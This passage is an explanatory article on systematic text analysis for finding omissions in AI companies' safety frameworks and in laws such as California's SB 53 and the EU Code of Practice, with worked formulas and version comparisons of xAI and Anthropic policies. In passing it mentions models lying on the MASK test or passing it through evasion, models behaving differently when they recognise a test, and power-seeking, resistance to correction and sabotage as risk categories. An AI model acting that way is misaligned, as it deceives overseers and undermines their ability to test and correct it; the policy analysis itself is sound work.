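# Systematic text analysis for finding what AI safety policies omit

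## What counts as an omission in an AI safety document

Systematic text analysis of AI safety documents checks what companies and governments write about the dangers of advanced AI against a fixed list of topics, under fixed rules, to find what the documents leave out. An analyst may find that a company's safety policy has no procedure for risks nobody has yet thought of, or that a law does not cover the kind of accident that later happens. The technique is a form of content analysis, which social scientists developed to study newspapers, speeches and party programmes. The AI documents are recent, and few companies had a written policy on severe risks before May 2024, when a group of companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul and promised to publish one.

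### The documents and their readers

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. The company writes it partly for its own staff and partly for regulators, investors and critics. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve such frameworks in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

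A model card or system card is a document that a company releases with a model or product to report its uses, limits, tests and safeguards. Its readers are customers, researchers and the developers who build on the model. Unlike a framework, which sets out what the company will do with all its strongest models, a card records what the company did with one of them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that cards vary in depth even between models from the same company.

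Legislatures and government-appointed experts write laws and codes of practice for companies, officials and courts. Analysts can check a company's documents against a law, and they can also look for gaps in the law itself. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported one such gap in the state's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). The law defines "critical safety incident" twice. Under the chapter on incident reports, tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, while under the chapter on whistleblowers, damage to property is enough.

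### What companies now have to publish

Omitting a required topic from an AI safety document can now be a legal violation under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). The act has applied since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models that a company uses only internally. A large developer that fails to publish a compliant document or follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subjects, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

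The corresponding text in the European Union is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter concerns "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding under the EU's AI Act, so a company that does not sign has to show compliance some other way.

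| | SB 53 | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the framework duty falls on those with revenue above $500 million | Signatories whose models carry systemic risk |
| Framework | On the company's website | Unredacted access for the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirmation; a public summary only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one |
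| Each new model | Transparency report on the website, at or before release; a model or system card may contain it | Model Report to the AI Office; public summary under a similar condition |
| Revisions | New text and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Changelog with reasons, version number and date |
| Withheld text | Redactions for trade secrets, security and similar grounds; the developer describes and justifies them as far as those grounds permit | Removals from the public summary to protect safeguards and commercial secrets |

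A Californian framework is public apart from its redactions, which the developer normally has to describe. A European framework may be available in full only to the AI Office. For example, METR's index lists Mistral AI among the companies without a published framework, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists it as a signatory. If Mistral has a model in scope, the AI Office should hold a framework that the public has never seen.

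Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2, 2026, the EU AI Office has also had the power to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

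### A definition of a gap

Let *d* be a document and *R* a reference list, that is, the set of items (risks, practices, legal duties) that an analyst checks the document for. A reading rule gives the document a score *s(d, r)* on each item *r*, with 0 for "not addressed". The gap set is then

G(*d*, *R*) = { *r* ∈ *R* : *s(d, r)* = 0 }.

Many studies use a stricter version that replaces "= 0" with "< *t*", where *t* is the lowest score that counts as adequate. In both versions, choosing a different document, list or reading rule can create or remove a gap even if the company's text stays the same.

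Whether a practice counts as omitted depends on which documents a study reads, and which versions. Stelling and colleagues read only frameworks, whereas an earlier SaferAI assessment counted everything a company made public. In 2022, for example, Anthropic researchers described open-ended red-teaming, a search for harmful behaviour without a preset list of harms. A study of all public documents could credit Anthropic with that practice, but a study of frameworks would do so only if Anthropic's framework included it. The argument for reading only frameworks is that an old research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. Stelling and colleagues used the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

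What counts as an omission depends on the list of requirements an analyst checks a document against. The EU Code calls for signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far. None of the ten topics in California's SB 53 calls for such a forecast, so a framework without one has a gap only under the Code. Turning a law into a list also takes interpretation. The Code requires a "high-level description" of a company's processes for assessing and reducing systemic risk. METR (2025), in a sample framework that marks the legal origin of its passages, interprets this requirement as calling for an account of five separate commitments. An analyst who lists the requirement as a single item can find at most one gap there, compared with up to five under METR's reading.

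Mistakes in the list produce false gaps, which are items reported as missing that the document didn't need to include. *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, implies that every frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, but the statute requires this only of large ones. A list based on the explainer would wrongly fault a small company for omitting these summaries.

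A list can also be too short. Martino Lena argues that companies make consequential decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. This is somewhat overstated, since the European Commission's Code requires signatories to keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and produce them on request. But the point holds for public documents, where an item that is on nobody's list will never show up as a gap.

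The reading rule matters most for borderline passages. Stelling and colleagues score each item from 0% ("not mentioned at all") through 10% (barely acknowledged) and 25% (partially addressed) up to 100%. On processes for discovering new kinds of risk, all twelve companies scored between 0% and 10%. With *t* at 25%, all twelve have the gap. If only a score of 0% counts as an omission, a company that scored 10% for a passing remark does not have the gap. Cohere's framework names radiological and nuclear risks but excludes them on the grounds that the research on them is immature. A rule that looks for any mention would count the topic as covered. The SaferAI researchers gave Cohere no more than 10% for its justification, though a more lenient reader might have given it more.

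### Five kinds of omission

"The policy leaves this out" can describe quite different situations:

1. The company never published the document. METR's index, as it stood in December 2025, names six signatories of the Seoul commitments without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
2. The document does not mention the topic. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read score 0% on the involvement of internal auditors.
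3. The document mentions the topic without a commitment. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development.
4. The commitment lacks a measurable condition or a responsible person. A company may promise to keep risk "acceptable" and give no number of deaths, amount of damage or concrete scenario that would exceed the limit. Or it may promise a review and name no reviewer.
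5. The company dropped a commitment in a revision. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and the final version of August 2025 did not.

Under the formula, a topic that the document never mentions scores zero. Vague or unassigned commitments usually score above zero, so they enter the gap set only if the analyst sets a higher threshold. The analyst must judge how much detail to demand, though the Code now gives some help on responsibility. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four roles that a framework must allocate: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

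When a company has not published a framework, there is no document to score, and analysts have to decide how to count the company. Stelling and colleagues left out the six companies without a published framework, so their median score of 18% describes only companies that had one. Counting each missing framework as 0% would lower the median to 13.5%.

A reader of the current text alone can't tell a dropped commitment from a topic the company never raised. To find dropped commitments, an analyst computes the gap set for each version and takes the items that appear only in the newer set. Legislation can lose provisions in the same way. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and SB 53 succeeded it. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the provisions that were dropped, including annual independent audits and a mandatory capability to shut a model down completely. Someone who read only SB 53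 wouldn't know that legislators had considered audits and dropped them.

### The vocabulary of content analysis

Content analysis turns text into data that a second person can check. The analyst begins with a corpus, the complete set of documents under study, and chooses a unit of analysis, the piece of text or the pairing that receives a score. The unit may be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Coders, which can now be programs as well as people, then apply a codebook, the written rules for deciding whether a passage addresses an item.

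The SaferAI study fits this scheme well. Its corpus is twelve frameworks totaling over 100 pages. Its unit is one company paired with one of 65 criteria, giving 780 scores. Its codebook is a checklist under each criterion and the percentage scale. One researcher scored three of the four subject areas, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. They worked until few disagreements remained, which differs from measuring how often independent coders agree before discussing their scores.

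Precision is the share of a method's results that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct results that it finds. Suppose eight of twelve frameworks have a whistleblower procedure, and a search flags seven frameworks, six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/7, or 86%, and its recall is 6/8, or 75%.

The search is less reliable for finding gaps than for finding passages. Each of the five frameworks it did not flag counts as a reported gap, but two of them do have a procedure, so imperfect recall has made 40% of the reported gaps false. Imperfect precision has also hidden one real gap, in the framework the search flagged by mistake.

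The problem grows as an item becomes more common. If a share *p* of documents address an item, a method has recall *c*, and it never flags a document wrongly, then the false share of its reported gaps is

*p*(1 − *c*) / [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)].

When *p* and *c* are both 90%, 47% of the reported omissions are false. In a hundred documents, the method would report ten real gaps and nine false ones. This would happen even though finding nine in ten of the relevant documents is good by most standards. The error is most likely to affect the most striking kind of finding, that one company lacks what nearly every other company has.

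### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

An analyst can prove that a document addresses a topic by quoting one passage, which anyone can look up. A claim that the document omits the topic is about every page, so a sceptic can test it only by repeating the search.

If a document addresses a topic in *k* passages, and a reader notices each with probability *q*, independently of the others, the reader misses all of them with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*. At *q* = 0.8, the reader misses a topic with one passage 20% of the time and a topic with three passages less than 1% of the time. False gaps should therefore cluster on topics a company mentions only once, perhaps in a footnote or an appendix. The formula underestimates misses when the passages share wording. A company that writes "speak-up channel" will probably use that term throughout, so a search for "whistleblower" will miss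 every instance.

A complete search also needs a defined scope. A reader can check the claim "Anthropic's framework does not mention X" in an afternoon. Checking "Anthropic has not published anything on X" also means searching model cards, papers, blog posts and the separate Frontier Compliance Framework that the company published in December 2025. No reading of texts can settle the claim "Anthropic does not do X". Analysts who report a gap should at least name the documents, versions and dates they covered, and the terms or rules they used, so that others know what the claim covers. Under the EU Code, an outsider may be unable to complete the search, because a published summary can prove that a framework contains something, but only the AI Office, which has the unredacted text, can establish that it is missing.

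## Choosing what a document is compared with

Analysts have taken their reference lists from the standards of other dangerous industries, the wording of a law or public promise, the provisions of peer companies, expert ratings, and earlier versions of the same document.

The result for a single clause can depend on which list the analyst uses. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI accepts a model for deployment if it lies less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts a question to the model neutrally and then again under instructions that give it a motive to lie. An analyst looking for a measurable limit would find one here, but an analyst looking for the amount of harm the company is willing to risk would report a gap, because a rate of lying doesn't translate into deaths or damage. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a commentary from a site that scores AI companies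 on safety, points out that evasive answers don't count as lies on MASK, so in principle a model could pass without ever telling the truth.

### Standards from other industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) assembles a standard for AI companies from practices in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. A company that follows it first identifies risks by reviewing the published literature, testing the model without a preset list of harms, and modeling step by step how each risk could lead to harm. It then sets a risk tolerance, a level of risk that it commits not to exceed, and chooses measurements to detect when it is near that limit. Next, it puts safeguards in place. Finally, it sets up governance, with a named owner for each risk, oversight by the board and an independent audit.

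Campos and colleagues tie the tolerance to two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking task. A key control indicator is a sign of how well the safeguards work. Each indicator has a threshold, and once a company has fixed the tolerance and one threshold, the other follows. Suppose a company tolerates at most a 10% chance per year that its AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, a tolerance the paper uses as an example. If the company's risk model puts the chance at 40% once the AI model reaches a certain hacking score, the safeguards have to remove at least three quarters of the risk.

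A list drawn from this standard can reveal what the whole AI industry lacks. Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance in this way. In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set the number for AI too, so its absence is partly a gap in the law.

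This kind of list can't show whether a company could fill the gap. Stelling and colleagues, who derived their 65 criteria from the standard, suspect that companies do poorly on risk analysis partly because the necessary methods may not exist yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) goes through risk management step by step and lists current practice separately from unsolved problems. An analyst can use such a review to distinguish a company that has ignored a known method from one that has no method to adopt.

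Some dangers of AI also have no counterpart in other fields. xAI notes in its framework that a model may change its behaviour if it recognises a test. Aircraft engines don't do this, so a list copied from aviation would omit it.

Ties between the people who write a list and the companies they score also matter. SaferAI staff wrote most of the standard and scored twelve companies with it. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had also contributed to the framework of one of these companies, G42, which came third. A company that knows the list in advance has an advantage, though G42's framework may simply be good.

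### The wording of a law or promise

A company can reject a comparison with aviation by arguing that aviation is a poor model for AI, but it is much harder to reject a comparison with a law the company must obey or a promise it made. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, published a table called *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). The table places passages from company frameworks beside the measures of the EU Code, such as its call for "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk.

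Government guidance can serve the same purpose. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues checked company statements against 42 practices that the UK government had proposed before the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The weakness of all such lists is that they omit whatever their writers overlooked.

Legal lists also become somewhat less useful once companies consult them when writing their policies. In August 2025, xAI described a catastrophe as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. xAI's December 2025 framework declares compliance with California's SB 53 and uses the statute's definition, which starts at death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Its June 2026 framework follows the EU Code, using the same four risk areas and much of the same vocabulary. An analyst who checked it against the Code's headings would find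 most of them covered. Yet the section on deciding whether a risk is acceptable mentions tiers and thresholds without giving a figure, and the section on loss of control no longer contains the limit on MASK. A legal list therefore works better if each item includes the detail the law requires, rather than just the topic.

### The provisions of peers

An analyst can also ask what a company would have if it copied the best provision of every competitor. The peer ceiling is the score of that imaginary document:

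*C* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · maxⱼ *sᵢⱼ*

Here *sᵢⱼ* is the score of company *j* on indicator *i*, and *wᵢ* is the weight of the indicator, with all weights adding up to 1. For each indicator, the analyst takes the highest score that any company reached, multiplies it by the weight and adds up the results. The following companies and scores are invented:

| Indicator | Weight | Company A | Company B | Company C | Highest |
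|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 0.3 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Outside audit | 0.3 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Whistleblower channel | 0.2 | 50% | 25% | 75% | 75% |
| Search for unknown risks | 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted total | | 35.5% | 39.5% | 30% | 64.5% |

The ceiling of 64.5% is well above the best company's 39.5%. It is useful for advising Company A, which could gain 24 points by adopting B's audit provision. A can't easily claim that the promise is impossible, since a competitor has made it. In the SaferAI study, the ceiling was 51% and the median was 18%.

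The calculation does not detect that the policies omit the search for unknown risks. No company addresses it, so the highest score is zero and no company falls short of its peers. The table still shows the omission only because the analyst took the indicator from another source. If the analyst had compiled the indicators from the companies' own provisions, the table would have no row for it. Scaling up the other weights to compensate would then raise the ceiling to 81%, and the industry would look more complete even though its policies were unchanged.

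The ceiling also tends to be too high when the scores contain errors, because it is the highest score. Suppose twelve companies all deserve 25% on an indicator, but graders mistakenly award 50% one time in ten. The chance that at least one company gets 50% is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%. Adding companies can raise the ceiling but cannot lower it.

The choice of peers also matters. Stelling and colleagues found that on 24 of their 65 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the five they regard as leading in capabilities. They suggest that the leaders could learn from smaller companies, or that companies with weaker models can more easily make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. A ceiling based on the top scores across both groups may overstate what a leading company could realistically promise.

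### Experts' ratings

With a list based on expert ratings, an analyst can check whether a document gives more space to more serious risks. A framework might treat four risks in detail and omit the one that specialists worry about most. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading company frameworks from A to F, and three ways of obtaining the grades. Outside researchers can fill in a survey or take part in a Delphi study, in which they grade the framework, discuss their reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. Alternatively, an auditor with access to staff and confidential documents can grade the framework. Delphi panels can also rate the risks themselves, and researchers have used such ratings to measure how far laws and guidelines diverge from experts' concerns.

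Ratings can supply the weights that other lists need, and weights can reverse a ranking. In the invented example, B beats A by four points. If experts' ratings gave capability thresholds more weight (0.5) than outside audits (0.1), A would score 48.5% and B 26.5%. The rubric avoids this problem by weighting all criteria equally, although by its own account they are unlikely to be equally important. Stelling and colleagues set the weights themselves.

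The rubric treats agreement among experts as weaker evidence than experiments or case studies, since experts may share a bias. A panel also can't rate a risk that none of its members has thought of. Averages can hide disagreement, since a mean rating of 3 out of 5 may come from a panel that finds a risk moderate or from one where half the members find it extreme and the other half negligible. An analyst who uses ratings to decide which omissions are serious should publish the spread along with the mean.

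### The document's own earlier version

Comparing a policy with an earlier version reveals dropped commitments, which a comparison with the best peer policies can miss. All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored close to zero on searching for unknown risks, but Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework had included a workstream for this.

The comparison takes six steps:

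1. Save the full text of both versions, with their dates.
2. Cut each text into clauses that contain one commitment each.
3. Match every old clause with the new clause on the same subject, wherever it now stands.
4. Mark old clauses without a partner as deletions, and new ones without a partner as additions.
5. In each matched pair, compare the verb, the person responsible, the numbers and the conditions.
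6. Look for a stated reason, and check whether deleted material has moved to another document.

A change of verb is easy to miss because the topic stays the same. Google DeepMind once promised in its framework that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing. In the next version, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". Both versions contain the term "safety case", so searching for it would not reveal the change.

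#### xAI, February to August 2025

xAI's draft of February 2025 and the final framework of August 2025 are similar enough to align clause by clause.

| Subject | Draft | Final | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and hacking knowledge | Example limits on five benchmarks, such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" | Four of the benchmarks, without limits | Limits deleted |
| Power-seeking and resistance to correction | Four example limits | No limits | Deleted |
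| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | No limit | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Added |
| Lying on MASK | Example limit of 50% | Less than 1 in 2 | Example became a criterion |
| Testing of safeguards by external red teams | "will" | No commitment | Deleted |
| Imminent threat of serious harm | "would immediately notify" law enforcement | "may notify", if xAI finds it warranted | "Would" became "may" |
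| Theft of the model by non-state attackers | "intend to implement" adequate security | "has implemented" it | Strengthened |

Most of the changes weaken the text, but some of the losses are smaller than they look. The draft's benchmark limits were placeholders, and it covered only future models. It also hedged the emergency measures that xAI "would" take, introducing the list with "including potentially". AI Lab Watch adds that the old limits were ambiguous and may have applied to a model's behaviour after xAI had added safeguards, in which case they weren't really capability thresholds.

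A less conspicuous deletion may matter more. The draft stated that safeguards are adequate "only if" the model's performance stays within the thresholds. This made the thresholds a requirement, although the draft allowed for exceptions. In the final version, the necessary safeguards "may depend" on how the model performs. Even if xAI had kept every number, exceeding one would no longer have meant that the safeguards were inadequate by the company's own standard.

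xAI's final framework gives no reason for the deletions. AI Lab Watch suggests one for biology and chemistry: xAI now relies on its safeguards rather than on the model's lack of ability, so it has no need for a limit on ability. For hacking, the commentary notes that Grok 4, xAI's model at the time, had scored well above the draft's example limits. That is suggestive, but it doesn't establish why xAI removed them.

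In August, xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. The December framework repeats that plan and contains the same two limits. By June 2026, the sections on weapons and loss of control no longer included either limit, but xAI had added a firmer duty to send authorities an incident report whenever the law requires one. An analyst who compared only the draft with the latest version would miss that the two limits were added and later removed.

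Companies may also edit a document without marking a new version. AI Lab Watch found that xAI removed the UK AI Security Institute's name and findings from Grok 4's model card on August 21 or 22, 2025, but left the card dated August 20. Proving the change requires a saved copy of the earlier version.

#### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a rewrite, is harder to match with the earlier text. Anthropic offers a redline, a copy with the changes marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but lists none for 3.0. In its changelog, Anthropic calls 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a blog post. Readers have to match the clauses by subject themselves, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI did in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

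The best-known change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns pausing. Version 2.2 (2025) opens by describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless adequate safeguards are in place. Version 3.0 (2026) has no such general commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause.

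In version 3.0, Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk. A footnote in version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The promise therefore depended on competitors both before and after the rewrite, but the default changed. Williams and Freund describe the old policy as starting from strong safeguards that Anthropic could relax, and the new one as starting from weaker safeguards that it would strengthen if others did or if it had a clear lead.

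They also found these changes:

- Security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model, known as RAND Security Level 4, moved from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry.
- Anthropic removed the threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It kept the much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.
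- Radiological and nuclear risks disappeared, and so did references to cyber operations.
- Anthropic added a risk category for sabotage by AI systems, a public roadmap of safety goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that also cover some models it uses only internally.

Anthropic did explain the rewrite. In the policy, it cites a collective action problem in which the least careful developers set the pace if one developer pauses while others continue. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) adds that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company could hardly meet the higher requirements alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, though readers could easily think it had bound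 itself.

A reason for the whole rewrite doesn't necessarily explain each deletion. The collective action argument fits the pause commitment well. It fits the security change less closely, because the announcement's example of the difficulty is Security Level 5, which RAND calls "currently not possible", while the standard that moved was Level 4. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal of radiological and nuclear risks, and they can only guess that Anthropic now considers a catastrophe from them unlikely. Anthropic writes that it deals with statutory definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents, so an analyst also has to check whether a risk removed from the policy still appears there.

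### How text and rubric produced two verdicts on SB 53

Two analyses on Stanford Law School's website judged California's SB 53 by the same ideals, the AI Life Cycle Core Principles, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In August 2025, *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* gave the draft bill 5 out of 5 for safety. In January 2026, *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated the enacted law "1 – Vague" on the same principle.

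The August analysis is the unedited output of a language model, Claude Opus 4.1. It uses this formula:

Score = 5 × (0.40 *O* + 0.30 *E* + 0.20 *D* + 0.10 *K*)

*O* stands for obligations, meaning enforceable provisions with words like "shall" or "must". *E* is the strength of enforcement, *D* is how well the text matches the definition of the principle, and *K* is the share of keywords found. The result rounds to the nearest whole number, and a bill without obligations can score at most 1. If each component runs from 0 to 1, a bill with full marks for obligations, enforcement and definition but no keywords scores 4.5, which rounds up to 5.

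Under this formula, a duty to publish a safety plan can score as high as a duty to be safe, because both use "shall". The January rubric has four levels, starting at 0 for "absent", and is based on particular mechanisms. The law falls short on safety under this rubric because it has no ban on deploying dangerous models, no prescribed method for scaling safeguards with capability, and no real-time monitoring.

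To separate the effect of the text from that of the rubric, an analyst would score both texts under both rubrics. If *S*(text, rubric) is the score on a common scale, then

total change = [*S*(draft, January) − *S*(draft, August)] + [*S*(law, January) − *S*(draft, January)].

The first bracket is the effect of the rubric, and the second is the effect of the text. Neither analysis includes *S*(draft, January), but their stated reasons allow a rough estimate of it.

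| Principle | Draft bill, August rubric | Enacted law, January rubric | Likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 5 | 1 | Rubric |
| Transparency | 5 | 2 | Mostly rubric |
| Accountability | 5 | 1 | Text and rubric |
| Governance | 4 | 1 | Text and rubric |
| Explainability | 3 | 0 | Mostly rubric |
| Cooperation | Listed as a gap | 2 | Mostly rubric |

In the August analysis, the draft got credit under safety for its safety protocols, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, incident reports and penalties. The enacted law has versions of all of these. Nothing in the August summary suggests that the draft included real-time monitoring or a ban on deployment, so it would probably have received a 1 in January too.

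Accountability is different because legislators actually removed the draft's requirement for independent audits. According to the January analysis, the mandatory audits in the vetoed SB 1047 would have scored higher. The draft also let the Attorney General update the rules, whereas the January analysis found no binding regulatory authority in the final law. This difference explains part of the fall in the governance score.

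The reader may also have affected the score. The August analysis publishes only final scores, without the values of *O*, *E*, *D* and *K*, so nobody can trace the 5 to particular passages. It also doesn't report whether the model would give the same score on a second run.

The length of the list also had a large effect on the result. The August analysis scored ten principles and listed another 27 as potential gaps, including accessibility, workforce effects and environmental impact. By that count, the draft omitted 27 of 37 principles, or 73%. The January analysis selected ten principles and found two absent, or 20%. Many of the 27 are outside the purpose of a law about catastrophic risk, and several overlap, with separate entries for fairness, bias and equity. A reference list should match the document's purpose and include each subject only once.

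### Which documents to read

Companies can rank differently depending on whether analysts read only their frameworks or everything public. Stelling and colleagues assessed only frameworks, partly for fairness, since large companies publish more and would benefit if every paper counted. They placed Meta slightly above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also scores safety research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score.

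Including only one framework per company no longer works well for Anthropic. Version 3.0 of its policy isn't meant to be comprehensive, and the company keeps its detailed goals in the roadmap, its assessments in the Risk Reports and its answers to legal requirements in other documents. A better rule would be to include every document that the framework or the law requires the company to maintain, and to leave out research papers and blog posts. The analysis would then include commitments that have moved to other documents, without rewarding companies for publishing more.

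The study also needs a cut-off date. The Future of Life Institute prints the version and date of each framework at the top of its table, which shows that OpenAI's text dates from April 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September. Without these details, readers can't tell when a finding is out of date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 8, and version 3.0 had lasted less than six weeks. When companies revised their frameworks during the SaferAI study, the researchers scored the affected criteria again and rechecked the other companies for consistency.

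Even counting the companies that have published no policy is difficult. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments, four joined later and twelve have published a policy. That leaves eight without one, but Stelling and colleagues name only six. The other two appear to be IBM and Samsung Electronics, which Campos and colleagues list among the original signatories. Giving all eight companies a score of zero, instead of only the six, would lower the SaferAI median to 10.5%.

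The Future of Life Institute instead gives DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud their own columns with no framework in them. This shows that the documents are missing, but of the three companies, only Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) had promised in Seoul to publish one.

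## Keyword searches

The easiest way to check documents against a reference list is to search them for keywords. A search takes seconds, anyone can repeat it, and it handles a thousand laws as easily as twelve company frameworks. But it finds words rather than topics, and companies describe the same thing in different words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) doesn't contain the word "pause", but it tells the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the highest danger level in any of three areas, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. It doesn't contain "whistleblower" either, but employees can report violations through the Raising Concerns Policy. Someone who searched only for those two words would wrongly conclude that the framework omits both topics.

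### The procedure

A careful keyword audit has six steps:

1. Define the concept in a sentence, so that it is possible to decide later whether a passage is about it. METR's sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
2. Collect terms from the definition, from the law or standard behind the reference list, and from several of the documents. Terms taken from a single document reproduce one company's vocabulary.
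3. Add synonyms, spellings and word forms. METR's sample has "cyber offence", while OpenAI's documents have "cyber offense" and "cyberoffense". A truncated term such as "misalign*" finds both "misaligned" and "misalignment". Truncation can also go wrong: "modif*", from METR's definition, finds a passage in which Cohere (2025) lists unauthorized "modification" among ordinary threats to information security.
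4. Clean the text and run the search.
5. Read every hit in context, and discard those that are about something else or that mention the topic only to exclude it.
6. Read a sample of the documents without hits from beginning to end. This shows how often the search missed the topic, and any new wording goes back into step 3.

An analyst who stops after step 4 has counted words, and still doesn't know which documents address the topic.

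### Damage to the text

Most frameworks are PDF files, which store the positions of letters on a page rather than sentences. A program that extracts the text usually keeps the page's line breaks. "Halt further development" occurs three times in OpenAI's framework, always in a narrow table column, and searching the raw text for the phrase finds nothing because a line break splits it each time.

Replacing line breaks with spaces repairs two of the three. In the third, a hyphen splits the word "development", so the analyst also has to rejoin words hyphenated across lines. Deleting the hyphen turns "radiolog-ical" back into "radiological", but it also turns "Long-range Autonomy" into "Longrange Autonomy" when a line ends after "Long-". It is safer to search two versions of the text, one with line-end hyphens and one without.

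Damaged text can make a keyword search miss passages without any sign in the results. In a copy of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* on a document-hosting site, the joined letters "fi" and "ffi" have become unrelated Asian characters, so a search for "benefits" or "efficacy" misses passages that contain these words in OpenAI's own file. The same fault would affect "artificial", "classifier" and "fine-tuning". An analyst can check for such damage by first searching the file for a few words it must contain.

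Tables also lose their structure. The cybersecurity row of OpenAI's risk table runs across two pages, so the word "Cybersecurity" ends up far from the rule about halting. A search for the two terms close together would miss the connection.

Cleaning can also remove too much. OpenAI defines "severe harm" in a footnote, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A script that strips footnotes would delete this definition, which the whole policy depends on. Dropping appendices would remove most of what OpenAI has written about safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Page footers and tables of contents are safer to remove, because they add hits but no content. For example, the footer of OpenAI's newer policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, repeats "governance" on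 every page.

The results of a keyword search in a translated document depend on the translator's choice of words. German *Sicherheit* and Chinese *anquan* can each mean "safety" or "security", so an English version may contain either. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026) compared policy documents, including a draft English translation of South Korea's AI law. If an English search of such a text finds nothing, researchers should search the original before reporting a gap.

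### One risk under several names

The phrase "loss of control" is a poor search term for company frameworks, even though it describes one of the most discussed dangers of advanced AI and one of four risks that signatories to the EU Code must assess.

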